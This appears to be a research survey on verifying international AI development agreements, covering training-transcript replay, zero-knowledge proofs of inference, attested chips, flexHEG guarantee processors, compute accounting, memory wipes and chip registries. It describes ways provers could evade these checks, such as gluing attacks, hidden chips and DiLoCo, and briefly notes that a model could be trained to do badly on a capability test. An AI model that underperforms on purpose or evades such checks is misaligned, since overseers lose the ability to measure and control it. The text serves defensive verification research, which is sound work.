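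A cheating developer may need only one false segment. The developer could train a permitted model for 50,000 steps, then continue the transcript with checkpoints from a secret run. Every segment before and after the join would replay correctly, provided the developer declared the later data, but the transcript would omit the secret run's training before the join. Choi and colleagues call this a gluing attack.

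Saving checkpoints more often makes random checks more effective for the same amount of computing. With a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, a 3% computing budget would cover just three segments, and the chance of catching a run with 10% false segments would fall to 27%. But more frequent checkpoints require the prover to store more data, and 1,000 checkpoints of one terabyte each take up a petabyte.

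### Cheap tests for every segment

Choi and colleagues looked for tests that need little enough compute for the verifier to run them on the whole transcript. The simplest test measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints. Jumping from one run to another usually produces an abnormally large movement, which the verifier can use to choose which segment to rerun.

A cheater can disguise the jump by inventing checkpoints that move gradually from one model to the other. To catch this, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model does better on text it has just trained on. They measure:

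memorisation = average error on unused text − error on the declared text

In an honest run, the model's memorisation of a segment's data is usually highest at the checkpoint right after that segment, then slowly fades. The invented checkpoints didn't show this pattern because nobody had trained them on the declared data. Measuring memorisation only requires running the model, and 1% of the data was enough in the tests.

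A verifier can use the same idea to check whether the prover skipped some of the declared data. Suppose that, between two checkpoints, memorisation rises by less than some cut-off for 10% of the unused texts but for only 2% of the declared ones. Skipped texts should behave like unused texts, so about 10% of them should fall below the cut-off. Even if every declared text below the cut-off was skipped, skipped texts can make up no more than about 2% ÷ 10%, or 20%, of the declared data.

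Choi and colleagues also make it harder to invent a training history that leads to a chosen model. They derive the random seed from a hash of all the training data and use it to set the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in the data changes both. Without this restriction, a cheater could start from weights close to the desired result, or arrange the data to steer training toward it.

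Shavit suggests that every run should start from weights generated by a short seed, which would also stop a prover from declaring one long run as several short ones. But developers often have legitimate reasons to start from an existing model, such as fine-tuning it. A practical rule would have to allow this and count the compute used to train the earlier model.

### What the tests miss

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and tested published checkpoints from models with up to one billion. Their new tests would take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any segments the verifier reran. Memorisation became clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. These models were tiny even by 2023 standards, so the results are encouraging but don't show that the tests would work on a leading model.

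Secret extra data is harder to detect than missing data because the verifier can't test whether a model has memorised text that the verifier doesn't have. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to one segment, the memorisation test didn't detect it, but the weights moved further than usual, and rerunning the segment confirmed the problem. A cheater could avoid the unusual movement by leaving out the same amount of declared data, but the test for missing data might then detect the omission.

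A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would still escape detection. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behaviours that a developer trains into a model). A prover might also disguise a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step.

The verifier also needs hardware that can rerun part of the training. Choi and colleagues suggest having the prover retrain a chosen segment on its own chips and save checkpoints more often. A segment of 100 steps could become ten segments of ten steps, and the verifier could keep dividing until the segments were short enough for it to rerun.

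### What later work changed

In 2023, Shavit expected even two honest repetitions of a training run to diverge. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes how to control the differences between computers so that an auditor can repeat the training and challenge the result. Arun and colleagues designed their referee and their fixed order of addition for training as well as inference.

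Exact replay would remove the tolerance that a cheater could use to hide small changes, but Cankaya's 2026 work on predicting how AI chips round numbers dealt with inference. A large training run also combines updates from thousands of chips, and the verifier would have to know the order in which those updates were added.

The source of the evidence has also changed. Shavit relied on the chip's own security and on computers that both sides trusted, whereas Cankaya relies on network taps and separate computers for each side. Cankaya's approach avoids changing the chips' firmware, but frontend taps don't capture the weights in the chips' memory. Samples from the accelerator links could help fill that gap. The prover still has to keep a detailed history that the verifier can check against the evidence.

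### How mature is partial re-running?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats partial re-running as part of compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its jobs, and the verifier reruns parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. The operator then has to show that there isn't enough unexplained chip time left for a violation.

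Even a small unexplained fraction of a large data centre's computing time can be enough to train a large model. For example, 10,000 chips provide 900,000 chip-days over 90 days. If the checks confirm 850,000 of them, 50,000 remain unexplained. Training PaLM would take about 30,000 chip-days at the speed Shavit assumes.

Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order" to build computing infrastructure that both sides trust. They expect most of the methods in their report to need years of research and development, and list trusted data centres among the projects that have to start early. They are more hopeful about physical inspections, which can often substitute for missing technology if governments allow enough access.

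Practical work is further along for inference than for training. Amodo lists training on agreed code and data among the claims a future agreement might need to verify, but its pilot uses DiFR, which checks inference.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores each attempt (called a rollout), and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) credits this method with the rapid progress of reasoning models, so a verification system can't treat it as a special case.

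Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. The model produces its training data as it learns, so the prover can't hash all the data in advance to fix its order.

The prover can still save the rollouts, and the verifier can rerun the training steps that used them. But that would show only that the prover trained on the saved text. The text could have come from a forbidden model, or the prover could have altered the scores. So the verifier would also have to rerun some rollouts as inference and repeat the grading. If a task used a live website or another outside service, the prover would need to have saved that service's responses too.

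The verifier must also know which weights produced each rollout. According to SemiAnalysis, waiting for every rollout to finish before updating the model wastes too much computing at large scale. Developers therefore update the weights while rollouts are still in progress, so a single rollout may begin with one version of the weights and end with another. The prover would have to log where in each rollout the weights changed. The verifier could rebuild the intermediate versions by replaying training from the last checkpoint, but any error in that replay would affect its check of the rollout.

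Rollouts also make it harder to enforce a rule that allows inference but bans training, because generating them is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests making developers account for more than 95% of their computing, which would leave less than 5% for secret rollouts.

### Synthetic data

Developers can also use one model to write training data for another. The verifier can still replay the training run, since the data exists before training starts and the prover can commit to it. But the replay doesn't show which model wrote the data or how much computing that took. If the agreement restricts either, the verifier also has to check the earlier model's records. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* raises the related concern that limiting chips to inference may achieve little if the inference produces good training data.

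Some of this checking already takes little computing. Prime Intellect, a company that collects synthetic data from other people's computers, reports that its checks use about 25 times less computing than repeating the original inference. In a run that produced four million samples, it counted 37 false alarms. These are the company's own figures. A contributor who wants to save on computing is also a much weaker opponent than a state hiding a model.

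### Training across several sites

Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Developers might normally prefer a few big sites, but a ban on large runs would give cheaters a reason to use several smaller ones. The verifier may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres.

Spreading a run across companies also weakens Shavit's chip inspections. If ten companies each contribute a tenth of the chips, an inspection of one company is much less likely to find the run. Shavit proposes treating all the companies as one prover and sampling from their combined chips, but this takes far more inspections and may be practical only for the largest runs.

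To replay a segment at one site, the verifier needs the updates that arrived from other sites. It can accept the recorded updates and check whether the site used them correctly, but an update could have come from training on forbidden data elsewhere. If both sites have taps, the verifier can challenge the records at each end to confirm that one sent what the other received, then rerun the work that produced the update. If the other site is secret, the verifier can see that an update arrived but has no records to check how it was made.

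## Could proofs or attested chips replace a shared evaluation environment?

Re-execution needs a place where both sides' computers can read the prover's data, but a prover would rather keep its secrets away from a rival's machine. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover runs the check on its own computers and provides mathematical evidence that the result is right. With remote attestation, an AI chip signs a statement about the software it is running. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees go further by placing a second processor beside the AI chip to check the chip's work and, if necessary, stop it.

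### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

Checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying table A by table B gives table C. Freivalds' algorithm tests the claim with a random list of numbers, r. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (1, 2):

B × r = (17, 23)

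A × (17, 23) = (63, 143)

C × r = (63, 143)

The last two results match. If the prover had changed the 22 in C to 23, C × r would begin with 65 and the test would fail. For tables with 16,384 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 4.4 trillion small multiplications, while the test takes about 800 million. The prover has to commit to C before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose a wrong C that passes.

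In this simple form, the verifier reads all three tables, but a zero-knowledge proof keeps them secret. The prover commits to the model's weights, writes the calculation as a long list of equations, and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes the usual methods. Sumcheck, which also relies on random tests, handles the multiplications. For operations that are hard to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

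The prover can derive the random tests from a hash of its earlier answers, so it can produce the whole proof alone and save it as a file. The verifier checks the file on its own computer, which could be in another country. None of the verifier's devices has access to the prover's data.

In Cankaya's system, the prover could answer a challenge by proving that it has data matching the challenged hash, and that a model on the approved list produced the answer in that data. The proof would have to cover the hashing as well as the model, but the hashing adds little work. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates that each 64 bytes of SHA-256 hashing takes about 7,500 equations, and assumes that one AI chip proves a million equations per second. A group of 150 one-token packets contains about 30 kilobytes, so one chip would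 take about four seconds to prove the hashing.

### How long a proof takes

Proving what the model did takes much longer. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it built with EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve needs about 9 seconds for 1,000 tokens. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours with the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que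 permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Proving every answer would be very expensive, but random checks need only a few thousand proofs. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 could prove 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about eight hours. Checking each proof takes 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor, so checking all 3,200 would take the verifier about 15 hours.

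The bigger problem is how little each proof covers. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens. By default, it checks only the one token that follows them (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*). An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but less strictly. FlashProve also doesn't check the random sampling of tokens, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as a complete, shorter one.

Solberg's system, Sable, covers whole replies of up to 16,384 tokens, including the random choices. It took 92.5 seconds on one chip to prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs. That makes Sable unsuitable for a model that a rival wants to steal, though it is acceptable for one that anyone can download.

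Another way to save time is to prove only a random sample of a model's layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes only one test run of this method, on a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

### The problem of rounding

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so FlashProve and Sable replace the floating-point model with a whole-number version. As with exact replay in whole numbers, every token would match only if the company served that version to customers. Anthropic compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with FlashProve's whole-number model, and none matched the model's top choice at every position, as Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. A company that had served the ordinary model therefore couldn't rely on an exact match to prove its old answers. FlashProve's looser test allows tokens other than the top choice, so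 it might accept some of those answers, but the proof would give weaker assurance.

The whole-number version may also be slightly worse. Solberg found that the whole-number version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a test of general knowledge. A company competing for first place would probably notice the difference, even if a customer might not.

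Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the floating-point calculation itself by writing the rounding rules as equations. They estimate this takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. One large matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, would take about 5 × 10^13 equations. At the proving speed they assume, 1,024 AI chips would need about 14 hours to prove it.

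Freivalds' algorithm can't shorten this, because its two calculations add the numbers in different orders. The rounding would differ, and a correct result could fail. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore have the verifier pick 4,605 entries of the result at random. The same chips could prove those entries in about seven seconds. If 1% of all entries were wrong, the check would miss every wrong one with a probability of about 1 in 10^20. If only one entry in 10,000 were wrong, it would miss them all 63% of the time.

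### Hiding the model's architecture

The equations in a proof normally follow the structure of the model, so a verifier can learn how many layers the model has, how large they are and how they connect. FlashProve hides the weights but not this architecture. That reveals nothing new about Llama, whose architecture is already public, but a developer with a better architecture would be giving it to a rival.

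Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose one public checking program for every model. The prover gives this program a secret description of the model's architecture, and the proof shows that the program ran correctly and accepted the results. The verifier receives only a hash of the description, but could still work out the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

Anthropic warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might also reveal something about the weights, and FlashProve has no defence against this yet. A prover could probably deal with it by releasing proofs on a fixed schedule, as the active warden does with packets.

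### Could a developer prove a training run?

Baker and colleagues estimated that proofs could make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim for an overhead below 10%, mostly by proving only samples of the run. They think a working demonstration is possible within about three years.

Before training, the developer would publish hashes of the training description, the dataset and the starting weights. At every step, its chips would hash six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer, while taps hashed the traffic between servers. When the verifier chose a step to check, the developer would repeat it on its own chips and then prove that the sampled numbers matched the published hashes and followed from one another.

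Proving one complete training step of Llama 3.1 405B would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest ten full-step proofs, 10,000 proofs of single operations and several hundred of intermediate size. Together, these proofs would cost about $326,000.

| Part of the overhead | Share of a $100 million training budget | Basis |
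|---|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight Llama model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate numbers | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for improved software; a simpler version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Proofs of sampled steps and operations | 0.33% | Estimate |

The overhead of making training repeatable rose from 1.6% with training texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with texts of 8,192. At the longer length, even the optimistic estimates total about 10%. Large runs also split individual layers between chips. The only usable repeatable setting for this reduced the speed of the links between chips by 64%, which could add another 6–10% to the time per step, although much of the delay might overlap with calculation on the chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose special software to fix this but haven't built it.

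The proof system is also still a design. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of full training in floating-point arithmetic for a model with even a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing such a proof the riskiest part of their plan and say that failure would force them to redesign it. The closest working system, VeriLoRA, proves single steps of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each proof takes about two to four minutes, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself, and uses whole numbers instead of floating-point arithmetic.

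The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several sites, so it leaves out much of what leading developers do. Its random checks can also miss a rare false step. If a gluing attack has one false step out of 100,000, that step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among the ten that the developer must prove in full. The smaller proofs might catch it, but most of them cover only one operation.

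### Attested chips

Remote attestation takes much less computation than a proof, because the chip only has to sign a report about itself. RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2023 framework for the technique, separates the roles involved. An attester produces evidence about its own state, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result.

In a data centre, the attester would be the AI server. As it starts up, its hardware hashes each piece of software before running it. A chip signs the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The verifier compares the hashes with those of approved software. The relying party might be a developer that gives only approved servers the key to its encrypted weights, or a regulator that lets those servers keep running. Companies already have their own reasons to want this. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference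 via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the approach as a way to protect its model weights and users' data.

These roles separate evidence from judgement, so the verifier can change its list of approved software without changing the chip. But a hash of the software at start-up doesn't show what the software did afterwards. To link an answer to a model, the approved software would have to hash the weights and sign the answer together with that hash.

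The verifier also needs to know that the signing key belongs to a real chip. Under RFC 9334, an endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for this. A company and its regulator may both trust Nvidia, but trust is harder to establish between China and the United States. For American data centres that use Nvidia chips, China would have to trust an American company not to help its own government sign false reports. China would also have to worry that Nvidia chips in its own data centres contain a backdoor that sends its secrets abroad. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this dependence on a few chip makers a serious weakness for any international agreement.

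The prover also has the chips in its own building. Attackers with physical access have defeated some commercial secure chips, so a state might extract a signing key and sign false reports with it.

### Processors that can stop a violation

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger device called a flexHEG. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", and all data and instructions to and from the chip must pass through that processor. Several chips could also share one enclosure and one guarantee processor.

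The guarantee processor can log what the chip does and leave the judgement to auditors. It can also apply the rules itself and sign a statement such as "this model took less than the permitted amount of compute to train", without revealing the exact amount. If the parties want enforcement, it can block further computation. To enforce a compute limit on a training run, the guarantee processors in a cluster would exchange signed messages, add up the operations and halt the run when the total reached the limit.

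Unlike a later audit, this could stop a state that would accept any penalty to get a forbidden model. Petrie and colleagues also consider terrorist groups, which may not care about being caught.

Enforcement needs a stronger enclosure than checking past work does. For checking, the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering, because a covert adversary won't want to leave any. But a state that decided to break an agreement openly could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the AI chip. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to disable the AI chip permanently, for example by burning out microscopic fuses, as soon as anyone tried to open it.

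The trusted computing base also becomes much larger. Unlike a network tap, a guarantee processor runs general-purpose software, can read everything the chip handles and can switch the chip off. Cankaya's design needs about 150 tap circuits for 200,000 AI chips, while flexHEGs could need up to 200,000 guarantee processors, all of which both sides would have to trust.

They would also have to trust whoever writes the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest the processor could require a software update every three months and block the chip if the update didn't arrive. A group of states could share control over these updates. But a country that depended on their approval would fear losing its AI chips in a crisis. One possible safeguard Petrie and colleagues list is to allow some uses permanently.

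Mistakes can also do more harm, because a false alarm in an enforcing processor could stop a training run on thousands of chips, whereas one in an audit leads to an investigation. Some rules are also difficult to automate. A flexHEG could stop training when a model became too capable on a test, but a developer could train the model to do badly on that test. Petrie and colleagues describe this as a very difficult open problem.

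The hardware would take about 3.7 to 7.9 years to introduce fully. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that building the processor into new AI chips would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for leading AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if a chip maker had started in April 2025, when the report appeared, the change would not be complete before about the end of 2028.

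A quicker option is to replace the network card in existing servers with one that contains a guarantee processor. All data leaving the server would still pass through it, so nobody would have to trust the AI chip. However, a separate card is easier to disconnect than a circuit inside the chip. Changing only the firmware would be quicker still, but would rely on the limited security of existing chips.

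### Which could replace the shared environment?

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Attested chip | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The mathematics and its own checking software | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering by its owner | The guarantee processor, the enclosure and the supply chain |
| What the prover must trust | That its own proving software leaks nothing | That the chip has no backdoor | That the device has no backdoor, and that whoever controls updates won't abuse them |
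| What the verifier learns | The agreed claim, and in some systems the architecture | Which software is running on which chip | The agreed claim |
| Can the parties check old records under new rules? | Yes, if the prover kept the data and can prove the new claim | Only for facts that the chip or its software recorded | Only if the device logged the work and the prover kept the data |

Zero-knowledge proofs come closest to replacing the evaluation environment, because neither side has to trust the other's hardware or a chip maker. They work best for showing which model produced an answer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that this looks feasible with current methods, and that an auditor could use it to check whether a company was running the same model that outside experts had tested. As with re-execution, the result covers only the records the verifier knows about, so the parties would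 still need compute accounting to find undeclared work.

A rule against banned uses is harder to check this way. The prover would also have to prove that it ran an agreed screening program on the conversation. If that program were a large language model, the amount of computation to prove could double. The prover could also apply a new screening program to old conversations, without new hardware. There would be nothing to screen if an attested chip had recorded only the name of the model, or if a flexHEG had approved the work without keeping a log.

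If a hardware error changed one number during the original run, the prover couldn't produce a valid proof of the recorded result, even if it had followed every rule. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. A missing proof wouldn't show whether the prover had cheated, so an agreement based on proofs would probably still need a shared evaluation environment to examine the failed challenges.

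## How can a verifier know that the records are complete?

A verifier could find no violation in any of the records it receives and still miss a forbidden training run that left no record. The prover might have used chips the verifier knows about and reported them as idle or busy with something else, or it might have used chips the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate gaps and point out that a rational cheater will use whichever is less risky. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false record but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden data centre, its chance of catching a careful cheater is about 10%.

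A cheater could also split a violation between known and hidden chips so that each part is too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this by setting the threshold for each gap at half the overall limit.

Network taps can help with known chips, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (Cankaya et al.) excludes hidden chips from the scope of its design.

### Accounting for the known chips

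Compute accounting compares the declared work with the total that the known chips could have done. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days supply:

10,000 × 720 hours = 7.2 million chip-hours

Suppose the declared jobs explain 6.9 million of these. That leaves 300,000 chip-hours, or 4.2%. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the gap could supply:

300,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 4 × 10^23 operations

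OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, but outsiders usually estimate about 2 × 10^25 operations. The gap is roughly 2% of that estimate, but still more than OpenAI needed to train GPT-3.

A fixed percentage gap would allow more secret work as the prover bought more chips. With 200,000 chips, a 4.2% gap would add up to the GPT-4 estimate in about ten weeks. An agreement should therefore limit the total number of unexplained operations rather than the percentage.

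Part of the gap will have an innocent explanation, because chips break down and wait for data. A prover can also make the gap look smaller by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. If those jobs needed 10% fewer chip-hours than the prover claimed, the prover would have another 690,000 chip-hours for secret work, more than twice the visible gap.

Baker and colleagues suggest catching this with sensors that measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. The verifier would look for jobs that ran suspiciously slowly, chips that used more power than the declared work required, and readings that didn't fit the kind of work declared. It would first need to know how fast each job should run and how much power it should take, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

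Precise measurements might require millions of sensors, one for every AI chip. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Baker and colleagues think that monitoring from outside the chip is best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared work. Small amounts will become harder to tolerate as developers learn to train capable models with less compute.

### Memory challenges and memory wipes

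A secret training run has to store its weights somewhere between steps. The verifier can use a memory challenge to test whether a device has room for them. The verifier has the prover fill the device's memory with known random data, then asks for the data at randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each answer. If the prover has stored a model there instead, it won't have the right data. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a timed test of this kind for AI chips, and Cankaya lists "memory pinging" as an optional addition to network taps.

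A memory wipe applies the same test to all the memory in a system. The verifier then lets the prover load only approved models and software, so any secret weights are lost unless the prover has a copy elsewhere. The wipe has to cover every device at the same time, or the prover could move the weights from one disk to another while the verifier checked the first.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports Amodo's first results. Filling a rack could take 500 terabytes of random data, which would need two to three hours to arrive over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo instead has the device generate the data from a short starting number by hashing. Each new value depends on earlier ones, and the verifier only has to calculate the values it plans to ask for.

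The device could also delete the data and recalculate an answer when asked. To prevent this, Amodo stores only values that would take too long to recalculate. Its processor computes 40.9 million hashes per second, or about 40,900 in the one millisecond allowed for an answer. Amodo therefore uses values that take at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate. This margin is narrow because a hidden processor 1.6 times as fast could recalculate a value in time if it had the full millisecond. The verifier could probably shorten the time limit, because reading the real data takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast network equipment adds only microseconds.

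Producing values that are hard enough to recalculate takes a lot of extra computation. In one calculation for 130 gibibytes of memory, the device had to compute about 2,000 values for every one it kept, which would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections made this much faster. Based on tests with H200 chips, samdorey estimates that wiping a GB200 compute tray (a server in a recent Nvidia rack), excluding its disks, would take 43 minutes.

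Including the 15 terabytes of disk space in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours at the speed Amodo measured. Its one-terabyte test disk averaged only about 160 megabytes per second when Amodo filled it completely, although the manufacturer advertises 4,000.

Both GB200 times are estimates scaled up from smaller tests, and they don't include the time for the challenges. If they are right, a daily wipe would take about 3% of a server's time without the disks, but including the disks would leave no time for anything else. Amodo is therefore looking at wiping several disks at once and at keeping storage outside the servers. It also needs to find a way to wipe the memory in network switches, and expects to leave up to one gibibyte unwiped because the operating system and drivers need it.

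### Why designers accept slow leaks

Wiping a server achieves little if the prover can send secret weights to another machine beforehand and bring them back afterwards. Taps monitor the official cables, but hidden equipment might communicate in other ways. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) aims to limit this hidden communication to a few thousand bits per second, because blocking it completely would be far more expensive. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Cankaya's working draft.

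A large model would take years to transfer at that speed, so racks couldn't exchange updates quickly enough for training. But text is much smaller than weights. At 5,000 bits per second and two bytes per token, a hidden channel could carry about 300 tokens per second, enough for a small secret chatbot service. The limit therefore protects well against secret training across several racks, but poorly against a few people using a forbidden model that is already inside.

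A standard formula from information theory gives the fastest possible rate for any channel:

bits per second = range of frequencies × log2(1 + signal strength ÷ noise strength)

The verifier can lower a channel's data rate by weakening the signal or adding noise. To keep a channel with a bandwidth of one billion hertz below 1,000 bits per second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

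MIRI suggests surrounding every group of eight racks with thin sheet metal and putting a radio jammer inside. Filters on the power cables and breaks in the cooling pipes would block signals from leaving along them. Since the verifier controls the jammer, it can subtract the jamming noise from what its sensors pick up and check for other signals. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of servers to look for hidden transmitters. To overcome the jamming, a cheater would need a powerful transmitter, which is easier to find.

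The parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or 0.1–0.5% of the racks' price. Guards and inspections are extra, and destroying ten racks to search them thoroughly would cost tens of millions of dollars each time. These estimates come from three weeks of desk research. MIRI recommends building a prototype and having experts attack it before anyone relies on the design.

### Making the links too slow for training

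The verifier can also limit the speed of the official links between groups of chips, since training needs far more communication between groups than inference does. If the links are too slow for training, the verifier only has to check how much data crosses them. The data can stay encrypted, and nobody has to store it or rerun the work.

Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin tested such limits under MIRI's supervision in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They used two servers with two A100 chips each and measured the average traffic between them:

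| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training two language models | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

They propose a limit of one megabyte per second for this set-up. They also tried to evade it with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for many steps before exchanging updates. Exchanging updates every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a burst of 150–200 megabytes per second, which was easy to detect.

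A hard limit would also slow DiLoCo down, though how much depends on compression. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, a full update of about 1.3 terabytes would take more than two weeks to send at one megabyte per second. If each training step takes ten seconds, DiLoCo would train for 83 minutes and then wait two weeks. Compressing the updates to a hundredth of their size would cut the wait to under four hours, and training would take about four times as long as it would without the limit. It is unclear whether such heavy compression would work for a leading model, but if it did, the limit could become much less effective.

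The right limit also depends on the size of the group. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 might need 1.4 megabytes per second, so a limit of one megabyte per second would block legitimate work. Loading a model also exceeds the limit, so it needs an exception. But larger groups and more exceptions make it easier for a cheater to train a model.

The prototype is easy to fool because it runs as software on the prover's own computers. It also measures traffic only every 15 seconds, so short bursts can go unnoticed. Amodo has built a version that uses programmable network cards instead. Neither version can show which model is running. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference and might stay below the limit. They also didn't test LoRA, which trains only a small number of weights and so produces much smaller updates.

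### Finding chips that nobody declared

In about two months, a hidden data centre with 10,000 chips could perform as many operations as GPT-4's training is estimated to have used. None of the methods above would reveal it, because the verifier wouldn't know where to install its equipment.

One solution is to track chips from the factory. A chip registry lists every chip's serial number, owner and location. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of chips throughout their lives, from manufacture to destruction. Suppose the registry contains one million chips and the prover has secretly moved 10,000 of them. By the earlier sampling formula, inspectors who ask to see 300 random chips have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They don't have to find the secret site, because the missing chip is already evidence. But the method doesn't work for chips that never entered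 the registry. Baker and colleagues think the parties could trace the owners of many existing chips, but still expect those chips to be a problem. They also suggest exempting people who own only a few chips, which would let a cheater collect chips through many small buyers.

Inspectors would need to visit the chips or check their location remotely. In one common approach, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within two milliseconds of the server sending the number, the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. But if the owner can extract the key, a different device can answer while the chip is somewhere else. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) considers recognising a chip by a fingerprint instead of a key.

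The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would help enforce export controls by directing the Bureau of Industry and Security to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. According to a law-firm advisory published by Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the bill by early October 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version. Both chambers must still pass the same text and send it to the president before it can become law.

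The bill was a response to reports that smuggled American chips were helping China's AI industry. It would give the United States better information about the chips it exports, but it wouldn't help China check chips that stay in America, and it wouldn't cover chips that China makes itself. An agreement between the two countries would need a registry that included both kinds of chips.

### Six layers of verification

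Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, which they call layers. In principle, each layer could check declared work and look for undeclared work on its own. Registries and inspections support these layers.

| Layer | How it could reveal undeclared work on known chips | How it could deal with hidden chips | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of everything they run | Chips stop working without regular approval | Serious security problems; the parties may have to replace existing chips |
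| Network taps | Traffic doesn't match the declared jobs | Locked servers, or tracking chips from the factory | Can fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other physical sensors | Readings don't match the declared jobs | Locked servers, or tracking chips from the factory | Can fit existing chips, but the analysis isn't solved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report the work | Staff or suppliers report the site | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
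| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Staff give inconsistent answers | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the work | The same methods reveal the site | Already in use for other agreements; effectiveness unclear |

In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that, without substantial research progress, a determined prover could probably get around the three technical layers. The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. International inspectors in other fields already depend on intelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, has often learned about nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

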